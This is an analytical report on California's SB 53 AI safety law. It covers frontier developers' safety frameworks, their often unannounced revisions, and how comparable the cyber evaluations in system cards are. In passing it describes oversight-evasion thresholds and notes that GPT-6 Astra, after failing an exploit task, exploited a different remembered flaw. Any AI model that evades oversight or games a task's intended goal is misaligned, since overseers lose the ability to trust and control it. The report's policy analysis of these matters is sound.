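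The list will not name models, give their operation counts or include frontier developers below the revenue limit. A company may first appear on the list years after training its first frontier model, if its revenue only then passed $500 million. It might also stay on the list for some time after it stops training large models, because companies renew their statements every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes.

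### The yearly review of definitions

California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer each year, which may change the law's coverage. Its first recommendations to the legislature are due by 1 January 2027, and as of 6 December 2026 it doesn't appear to have published them.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, presents recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, including baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during both training and deployment. These could eventually extend to models that developers don't have to report on today, but they are proposals and don't replace the department's review. The Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, published eight days earlier,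 lists which companies to cover as one of the design choices California faces at the start of implementation.

The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered, whether the test is simple, how it compares with federal and international standards, and what companies, academics and others think. The first two aims conflict. If the test is based on the number of operations used in training, a developer can plan that number in advance, but outsiders can't check it. If the test is based on capabilities, outsiders can test a model once it is public, but the developer may not know before training whether it will pass a given level.

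The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and officials can also designate models trained with less compute on the basis of their capabilities, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*. California could fairly easily adopt the EU's threshold, which would cover any Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. But if efficiency tripled every year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about two years of progress. Designation by capability would remain effective longer, although officials would first have to learn that a model was capable enough to designate.

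Another possible test is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have discussed using it to limit the pace of development. This test would cover a highly capable model trained with few operations, and developers can forecast the loss. But it would not reflect anything the model gained from reinforcement learning, and outsiders usually can't check the figure because they have no access to the raw pretrained model.

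Any change to the definitions would affect the data. If the legislature lowered the threshold for 2028, the number of reports could jump that January even if companies were releasing no more models than before. To avoid misreading the jump, a forecaster could note the definition in force for each report and, where operation counts were available, plot the models above 10^26 separately.

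## What do the published safety frameworks say, and can changes in them be followed?

Six large American developers have published or revised a safety framework since December 2025. They define most of their capability thresholds in words, so the thresholds are rarely comparable across companies. A reader can follow changes within one company by comparing the old text with the new one. The developers' own summaries of their revisions omit most of the changes or describe them vaguely.

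### The frameworks so far

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study, collects every public version Zhu could find of twelve developers' safety frameworks. All twelve developers published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The table, which draws mainly on that collection, shows which document each of the six companies appears to use for SB 53.

| Developer | Document | Public version on 1 January 2026 | Latest version by September 2026 | Separate voluntary policy |
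|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | 24 July 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | None | 28 May 2026 | Preparedness Framework |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 22 September 2025 | 17 April 2026 | None found |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | February 2025, under another name | 7 April 2026 | None found |
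| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2026 | None found |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 | None found |

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its compliance document almost five months after the law took effect. Until then, its main public framework was the Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

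Anthropic and OpenAI both name SB 53 as a reason for their documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the public summary of the company's framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The other companies' documents are less explicitly linked to the California law. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions SB 53 only in the web address of an Anthropic post in a footnote. Microsoft's list of changes mentions "regulatory obligations" without naming any. xAI probably had the law in mind, since it retitled its framework two days before SB 53 took effect and the new title is nearly the law's own term.

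Zhu's collection also includes frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and Nvidia. Of these, only Naver, a South Korean company, has issued a new version of its framework since 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether SB 53 covers any of the six, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Companies with two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary policy alongside the framework the law requires. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what it considers best practice, even where this differs from legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and says that its governance framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

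A reader who tracks only one of a company's documents can easily misdate a change. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, but Anthropic did not revise the threshold for automated AI research in its compliance framework to match until 24 July. For those 16 days, the two documents apparently had different thresholds for the same capability, so anyone recording a result from that period would need to know which document it referred to.

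Commitments can also move from one document to the other. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy a commitment to plan audits of its security program. Its compliance framework contains a more general statement that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu classifies this as a move, but Anthropic's announcement of the new policy doesn't connect the two passages. A reader following only the voluntary policy would record the commitment as removed.

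OpenAI's two documents cover different models and use different scales. The governance framework covers models that fall under SB 53 or the EU's rules for models with systemic risk. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on a legal computing threshold, so it can apply to efficiently trained models that fall below SB 53's. The Preparedness Framework's levels include High and Critical, while the governance framework uses Tiers 1 to 3 and doesn't explain how the two scales correspond.

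The documents probably also differ in legal force. SB 53 allows penalties when a large developer fails to follow its published framework, but it doesn't require anyone to keep a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included commitments to pause development unilaterally until the company openly removed them in February 2026. A forecaster may therefore learn more about how a company will act from its voluntary policy, but the legal document is the safer basis for a data series that has to continue.

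In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team argues that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need separate documents, and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single one. A single document makes data collection simpler, since each threshold has one definition and each change has one date.

### Comparing thresholds for cyberattack

OpenAI has three tiers for cyberattack, and Google has one threshold. In shortened form, they are:

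| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Tier 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack |
| OpenAI Tier 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small organizations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI Tier 3 | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
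| Google cyber uplift level 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

A model in OpenAI's Tier 3 would very likely also meet Google's threshold, because a model that could break into many critical systems by itself would add a great deal of expected harm. But a model might meet Google's threshold without reaching Tier 3, by helping many existing attackers use familiar methods. OpenAI could place such a model in Tier 2 or even Tier 1. If OpenAI put a model in Tier 2 in March and Google reported crossing its threshold in June, a reader could not conclude that Google was three months behind.

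The companies also use different baselines. Google counts the additional harm relative to a world without generative AI. In Tier 1, OpenAI compares a model with undated "publicly available resources". That baseline may rise as free AI tools improve, so the same model could seem to add less risk a year later. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI avoids this problem in Tier 2 by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021.

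A company may report that a model has crossed a threshold without having shown that the model is that capable. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main levels to warn that a model may soon reach one. If a model trips an alert but Google judges it still far from the main level, Google can move the alert threshold. The framework gives no numbers for these alerts, so someone reading only the framework would not see the change. The early-warning threshold that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed in 2025 was one of these alerts, so passing it doesn't show that the model had reached Google's main cyber level.

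Anthropic also uses tiers for cyberattack risk, but it revised its tiers in every risk category on 2 March 2026. Two models that it placed in the same tier, one in February and one in April, may therefore have met different definitions. Anthropic's Tier 2 also isn't necessarily equivalent to OpenAI's.

Thresholds for loss of control differ even more. A model reaches OpenAI's Tier 2 if it can match an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade several kinds of detection. Google has a lower-level threshold for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. xAI's December 2025 framework instead allowed the company to deploy a system if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of honesty.

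The rules from OpenAI, Google and xAI can't be compared on one scale, because OpenAI's and Google's concern what a model can do, while xAI's concerned how often its model was dishonest. An outsider with access to the model and the test could have directly checked only xAI's rule. In June 2026, xAI replaced that rule with a general promise to apply risk criteria with a margin of safety.

### How the frameworks scored before SB 53

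Vague thresholds are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of developer and criterion, it recorded a score, the supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

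Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company using the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice from any company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
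| Governing risk decisions | 20% | 75% |

Developers scored lowest on subjects that matter to a forecaster. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already identified. Their plans for containing loss of control consisted mainly of research directions. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

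Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments rather than their actions, and assessed whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. They acknowledge that the scoring involved judgment. Aviation and nuclear power are demanding comparisons for a much younger industry, so the low totals don't by themselves show that the companies managed risk badly. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative, because at least one developer had already made each commitment needed to reach 54%.

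The paper appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. By September 2026, at least six of the twelve companies had revised their frameworks and OpenAI had added its legal document. As a result, many of the paper's scores are for outdated versions. Scoring the new versions on the same 65 criteria would produce a small but useful series on how specific the commitments are over time.

The closest available update to the Stelling scores uses a different method. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described the newer frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as fuller than before but found that they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions. This suggests that some of the old weaknesses persist, but it doesn't show how much the Stelling scores would have changed.

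### Measuring changes that developers don't explain

Forecasters also need to know when a framework changes, and they can miss changes by relying on announcements. Google published version 3.1 of its framework without a separate press release. Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a section about it to a post from the previous September, where few people would look for news.

Zhu measured how much readers learn from developers' published accounts of their framework revisions. These accounts can be changelogs, announcements or redlines (marked-up copies showing every edit). The full collection contains 43 framework files, some of which replaced earlier files without a new version number, and 9 companion documents. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

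A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however strongly or weakly. A change to it is material if it affects at least one of six things:

- the scope;
- the threshold or trigger;
- who has to act;
- the strength of the obligation;
- what the developer will disclose;
- what must follow from a result.

Zhu then considered what someone who read only the developer's account would learn. A change is "announced" if the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account identifies the commitment or its general class without giving the direction or substance. It is "silent" if the account doesn't identify the change even that loosely. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number silent, then

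strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*.

In Google's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, for example, Zhu found 27 material changes. Google's six-item changelog announced 14 of them, partially announced 10 and omitted 3. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 48% (13 of 27). The lenient rate, which counts only the omitted ones, is 11% (3 of 27). One changelog item is "Included more detail on our risk management process", which gives little indication of what changed.

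Google did better on the strict rate than any other developer with an account. Even so, its changelog fully announced none of the six commitments that it weakened, compared with eight of the ten that it strengthened. The eight revisions with accounts were as follows:

| Revision | Date of new version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary policy, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
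| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

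Across all eight pairs, the strict rate was 64% (252 of 392 changes) and the lenient rate was 30% (118 of 392). About a third of the changes were partially announced, so a reader would know roughly where to look but not what had changed. The other four of the twelve pairs were xAI's. They contained 88 material changes, and the company published no account of any of the four.

The rates depend on how finely a coder divides the text. When Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments, and treated a section as announced if the account fully announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49%. Longer accounts weren't much better than short ones. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unexplained, but this pattern is weak because there are only eight pairs.

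Changes to thresholds and triggers had a strict rate of 60% but a lenient rate of only 18%, the lowest of the nine categories of commitment. Readers can usually tell from a developer's account that something about a threshold has changed, but often not what. In September 2025, for example, Google removed a number from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold had required progress to be "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version required substantial acceleration "from historical rates", and Google's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened". Before the change, a report that a model had reached this threshold would have suggested that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled, but such a report would now give no figure for the speedup.

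### Are the frameworks getting weaker?

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a nonbinding section. Meta openly announced one of these changes. Its old framework called for it not to release a model externally if the model reached the "high" risk level, but the new one allows release with sufficient safeguards. Microsoft had committed to discussing how to improve its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence", so readers could not tell from it whether the discussions had become more or less frequent.

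The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. The result depends heavily on what one counts. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakening would make up 48% of all changes, although that would be too generous because some additions may be vague or trivial. Zhu also classified changes that went in both directions as weakening. Excluding those lowers the original 75% to 70%.

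Developers were less likely to say clearly that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. Under the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient definition, which counts a change as disclosed if the company mentions the general subject, the figures were close, at 33% and 30%. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since changelog writers may be most interested in what they have added.

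### How much weight the study can bear

Zhu wrote the coding rules, was the only human coder, and decided the disputed cases. A Claude model helped produce the first set of codes, and further checks also used Claude models. Because Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies in the study, independent human coding would be especially valuable.

The models agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether an account had announced them. On the second question, two other Claude models scored about 0.6 on a standard measure of agreement with Zhu's codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced". The difference between weakenings and strengthenings also depends on that distinction, so it is less secure than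 the overall strict rate.

After Zhu re-examined 249 disputed rows, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partially announced. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that most changes were not explained in the accounts, but the 30% is only a rough estimate of how many were missed completely.

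The study also provides less evidence about SB 53 than its headline might suggest. Six of the twelve new versions appeared before the law took effect. Anthropic's large revision in February 2026 came afterwards, but it changed the company's voluntary policy. None of the twelve pairs consists of two versions of a document that Anthropic or OpenAI wrote for SB 53, because OpenAI had published only one version when Zhu collected the files and Anthropic's earlier versions were unavailable.

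The 2026 revisions by Google, Meta and Microsoft give a rough figure more relevant to the law. They contain 129 material changes, with a strict rate of 66% and a lenient rate of 39%. The level of unexplained change is still high, but three revisions can't show whether SB 53 made companies' explanations better or worse. Zhu's own comparison, in which the strict rate was 60% before the law and 67% after it, is also too small to show this, with three revisions in one group and five in the other.

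### When the old version disappears

A forecaster who has both versions of a framework can compare them to find changes the company did not announce. If the old version is no longer available, the forecaster has to rely on the company's description of what changed.

Anthropic's legal framework has this problem. By the time Zhu collected the documents, the company had withdrawn versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 from the portal where it hosts the framework. Only version 2 remained, with this changelog:

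| Version | Date | Main changes listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | First version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised tiers in all four risk categories and introduced early tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical or biological weapons |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the automated research threshold again, to match the voluntary policy |

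The changelog dates the changes and identifies the thresholds, but it doesn't give the old wording or show whether a threshold became easier or harder to reach. If Anthropic reported in January that a model was below the weapons threshold and in July that a new model had crossed it, a reader could not tell from the published text how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the threshold's definition. The changed test in the invented series of task lengths caused the same problem, but here nobody outside the company can apply the old definition alongside the new one.

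Changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy are much easier to follow. All nine versions are public, and Anthropic has published redlines for five of the eight revisions, though not for version 3.0, which it called a "comprehensive rewrite". Google's framework links to its three earlier versions.

Developers can also change a file without giving it a new version number, and Zhu found nine such replacements. Most of the edits were trivial, such as corrections to spelling or links, but a file that Meta replaced in March 2025 had two material changes. One narrowed the framework's scope by deleting words that had covered models that match the existing frontier without exceeding it. A citation to "version 1.1" could therefore refer to either set of rules.

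Outsiders have begun to keep their own records. Zhu's public collection includes the files and a digital fingerprint of each, so anyone can check whether a later download is identical. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, keeps an index called *Published company policies* that makes different versions easier to find. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. These archives can preserve every version from now on, but they can't recover earlier versions that nobody saved.

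### A list of every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, say whether the change strengthens or weakens it, and make each entry checkable against the text. SB 53 requires only the new text and a justification, while the EU's code of practice requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. Under either rule, a company could explain a change with a general statement about "refined processes", which would leave a forecaster unable to adjust a data series for it.

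An entry for Google's removal of the doubling figure might read: "AI research threshold: removed the example of a twofold increase over 2020–2024 rates; less specific." It would take a minute to write, and forecasters would know from it that reports before and after the change were not equivalent. Google's whole revision from 3.0 to 3.1 would need 27 entries, which would fill a page or two.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised changelogs with justifications for material updates to their legal frameworks, so the proposal would extend an existing practice. A redline would take even less work because software can produce it, but it would leave out some of what a good list would provide. Zhu examined one of Anthropic's redlined revisions and found 15 marked passages. Six were editorial, and the other nine accounted for five material changes. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic published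 nothing that gave the direction of two of them.

Developers would have some room to describe changes favorably. A company that raised one part of a threshold and lowered another could say it had strengthened the threshold, and Zhu found 54 changes that went both ways. Companies and outsiders could also disagree about which changes are material. Publishing a redline with the list would let readers check both judgments.

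Readers would also need the old text, which they lack for Anthropic's compliance framework. A duty to list changes would work much better if developers also had to keep every earlier version online.

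## Can transparency reports be compared between developers and over time?

A developer's filings often show that its new model is better at cyberattacks than its last one, but seldom by how much. Readers can almost never use developers' own figures to rank models from different companies. Because the law requires only summaries of results, the fairest test of this uses the longer system cards and one risk that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all assess.

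### One risk, three developers

Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and has seven pages on cyberattack.

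All three companies have released newer models since then. But the two September cards are well suited to comparison because they came out at almost the same time and share two public benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which both test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A third benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, tests whether a model can find flaws in browser software.

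| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Closest match at Anthropic or Google | Direct comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Six automated tests, four of them public, plus testing by experts | Anthropic also uses ExploitBench and ExploitGym; Google cites SEC-bench Pro | Only in pairs |
| Metric | On ExploitBench, the average share of 16 stages reached | Anthropic's ExploitBench percentage | Only if the scoring rules match |
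| Tools and effort | On ExploitBench, source code, the official fix and debugging tools, at several levels of effort | Google's SEC-bench Pro score, from a model without guardrails | Only if the setups match |
| Attempts | Five per flaw on ExploitBench, with the results combined | Anthropic's ExploitBench runs | Only if the number matches |
| Threshold | OpenAI's Critical level | Anthropic's tiers; Google's cyber uplift level 1 | No |
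| Verdict | Meets Critical | Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 matches or beats Mythos 5 | No |
| Outside evaluators | Irregular, a security lab | The UK's AI Security Institute, for Claude Opus 5 | No |

None of the seven rows allows a direct comparison of all three companies. Four rows could support a comparison between two companies if the conditions matched, and the other three rows can't support any comparison.

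ExploitBench comes closest to allowing a direct comparison. OpenAI's Astra scored 100%, while Anthropic's Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, scored 78%, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. The real gap could be larger than 22 points, because 100% is the maximum score. It could also be smaller. OpenAI thinks its scores may be inflated because Astra had seen old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI had also changed its scoring since its previous card to bring it closer to the public leaderboard, which raised scores slightly.

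ExploitGym is probably a better basis for comparison, since no developer's model has scored near the maximum. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and Anthropic includes the test in its September card.

Scores on the third shared benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, can come from different versions of the test and different graders. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Carbon on 28 October as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro with its guardrails off, according to The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI ran the May 2026 version of the test, which has 183 flaws from two browser engines. A later version adds Linux tasks. OpenAI also judged that the public grader couldn't reliably identify which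 flaw a model had found, so it added a second AI agent to check. Before comparing Carbon's score with Astra's, a reader would need to know that both companies used the same version and grader.

### Attempts and refusals

The number of attempts matters more than it may seem. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

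1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt at a task would score 10% with one attempt, 41% with five and 81% with sixteen. Developers have good reasons for choosing different numbers of attempts (*k*), since some attackers can easily retry until they succeed once, while others must succeed early to avoid detection. A forecaster can't convert a score at one *k* into a score at another without the results of individual attempts, because the chance of success per attempt (*p*) varies from task to task.

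Refusals cause a similar problem. Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests, so a low score can mean that a model couldn't answer or that it refused to. On a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio, Astra scored 55.78% as marked, and 63.11% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, got 57.8% from a pre-release version. On another biology test, Astra scored 63.33% as marked, which is below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%, but 90% with refusals counted as correct.

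OpenAI publishes both figures, so a reader can choose one and use it consistently. If a developer published only one without explaining how it treated refusals, readers could not tell a more capable model from a less cautious one.

### Verdicts on different scales

The verdicts are also hard to compare, because the companies' frameworks define levels differently and the companies gather different evidence for them. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind studied examples of major attacks, estimated the cost of each step with experts, and asked how far AI could reduce it. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, concerns what a model can do by itself against well-protected systems.

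Google's scale also has few levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed an alert threshold in 2025, so these two results alone don't show whether capabilities advanced between the models.

Even one company's verdicts can be hard to connect to its numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, says in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic's marginal decisions about thresholds are "a function of vibes". In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what number would have changed that conclusion. Without that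 number, a forecaster can extend the series from 8.4 to 15 days but can't say where the threshold is.

### Following OpenAI through 2026

Comparisons within one company should be easier, because the same people run the tests and can rerun them on old models. OpenAI's 2026 system cards are a good test of this, since its cybersecurity rating changed twice in seven months.

| Date | Model | Main cyber tests | Verdict |
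|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Professional hacking puzzles, CVE-Bench, Cyber Range | High, as a precaution |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Included ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro | Below Critical |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Six automated tests and expert testing | Critical |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Tests for the Critical level, with further tests for information | Critical for both |

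OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is detailed enough for a reader to recalculate some of its results. Its Cyber Range tests whether a model can carry out a multi-stage attack in simulated networks. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. For this release it used 15 scenarios, four of them new, and reported pass rates for four models. The last column below leaves out the new scenarios.

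| Model | All 15 scenarios | 11 older scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 53% | 73% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 91% |

GPT-5.3-Codex leads on both sets, but its gain over GPT-5.2-Codex is 27 points on the full set and 18 on the older one. The 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking is also misleading, because four scenarios that the model never attempted were counted as failures.

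The older set had changed too. OpenAI repaired one scenario after finding an unintended weakness in it during the release of GPT-5.2-Codex. That model passed the scenario and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it, perhaps because the earlier model faced an easier version. (In the card's text, the pass is attributed to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which contradicts the card's own table.) GPT-5.3-Codex passed the other ten older scenarios, so OpenAI needed harder ones to leave its next model room to improve.

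Outside results from the same card give a different picture. Irregular tested the models on three groups of challenges:

| Challenges | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading defenses | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking on any measure in these figures, although it scored far higher on OpenAI's cyber range. Differences in setup may explain some of the disagreement. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding tool, with web search, but ran the two older models in its own software. Irregular also used only a subset of its challenges. A forecaster who had only the internal results would see a large advance in February that might not appear in the outside results.

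By September, OpenAI no longer used any of February's three tests to assess its new flagship, Astra. It retired the puzzles and CVE-Bench because models were solving nearly all of the problems in them, and its list of six automated tests for Astra doesn't include the Cyber Range. The February and September results therefore can't be compared directly. A model tested on both sets would link the results only weakly, because recent models all get similar scores on a saturated test.

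The basis for the verdict also changed. In February, OpenAI had thresholds for its three tests and would consider a High rating only if a model passed all three. The Critical level, worded much like Tier 3 in OpenAI's governance framework, requires a model to be able to exploit unknown flaws or devise new kinds of attack by itself. ExploitBench can't establish either ability, because it gives the model a known flaw and its fix.

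Tests by experts provided more direct evidence. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI then wrote that it "believes" Astra meets the threshold.

These demonstrations are better evidence of danger than a benchmark score because they involve real software, but they are worse trend data because they are hard to repeat. If an expert spends weeks using one model to look for flaws in a browser, the browser's developers will have fixed the flaws that model found by the time the expert can test the next one.

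OpenAI's cybersecurity rating has also stopped being informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both of November's models are rated Critical. This appears to be the top of OpenAI's scale, so future models can get much more capable without their rating changing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does usefully separate the tests that inform the Critical decision from those it reports for information.

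Someone who collected only new, separate system cards would miss three of OpenAI's models. OpenAI described GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix that it added to Astra's card on 22 September, almost three weeks after publication. In October it covered another model in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also warns that the values for older models in a comparison table can come from later versions of those models and can differ from the values it published at launch.

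### What a precautionary verdict records

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The model passed the thresholds on all three tests, but OpenAI considers passing them necessary, not sufficient, for High capability because the tests are easier than attacks on well-defended networks. It applied the High safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. The date, 5 February, therefore marks OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High, not a measurement showing that it was.

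The underlying measurements were close in places. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked the necessary consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. If both had three attempts at each of the 34 tasks, they differed by about three successes in 102 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent, the standard error of the difference is

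√(0.87 × 0.13/102 + 0.90 × 0.10/102) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points, so a three-point difference could easily be chance. The puzzles showed no material change either. Only the Cyber Range had a large gain, and it came partly from the new scenarios.

OpenAI's caution makes sense as safety policy, because applying safeguards a few months early does less harm than releasing a dangerous model without them. But the 5 February date reflects OpenAI's risk tolerance, so forecasters can't use it as the date when models became capable of High-level attacks.

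The crossing is better recorded as a range of dates. It came after GPT-5.2-Codex if OpenAI was right about that model, and no later than 3 September if Astra is at Critical, the more demanding level. These verdicts can't narrow the range further, but test results for models released in between might.

The estimated speed of progress depends heavily on when OpenAI's models first reached High. Taken at face value, the two dates imply that they went from High to Critical in 210 days. If GPT-5.3-Codex was really below High and a later model first reached it in July, the gap was under ten weeks. If GPT-5.2-Codex had already reached High and OpenAI underrated it, the gap was longer than 210 days. The date of the Critical verdict is also a little late as a measure of capability, because OpenAI had determined before release that Astra might reach Critical and had strengthened its internal security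 in response.

Precautionary verdicts also make companies harder to compare. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, but one assigns the higher level as soon as it can't rule that level out, while the other waits until a model has demonstrated it. The cautious developer will seem to be ahead. If the second developer then adopts the same rule, its models will seem to have suddenly improved.

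A precautionary rating can even be lowered without any loss of ability. Astra still has a precautionary High rating for biology, and OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change it. A data set could handle these cases by using three values instead of two: ruled out, not ruled out and demonstrated. GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra would then have different values for the High level, and the series would show what OpenAI knew at each point.

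### Models that recognize tests

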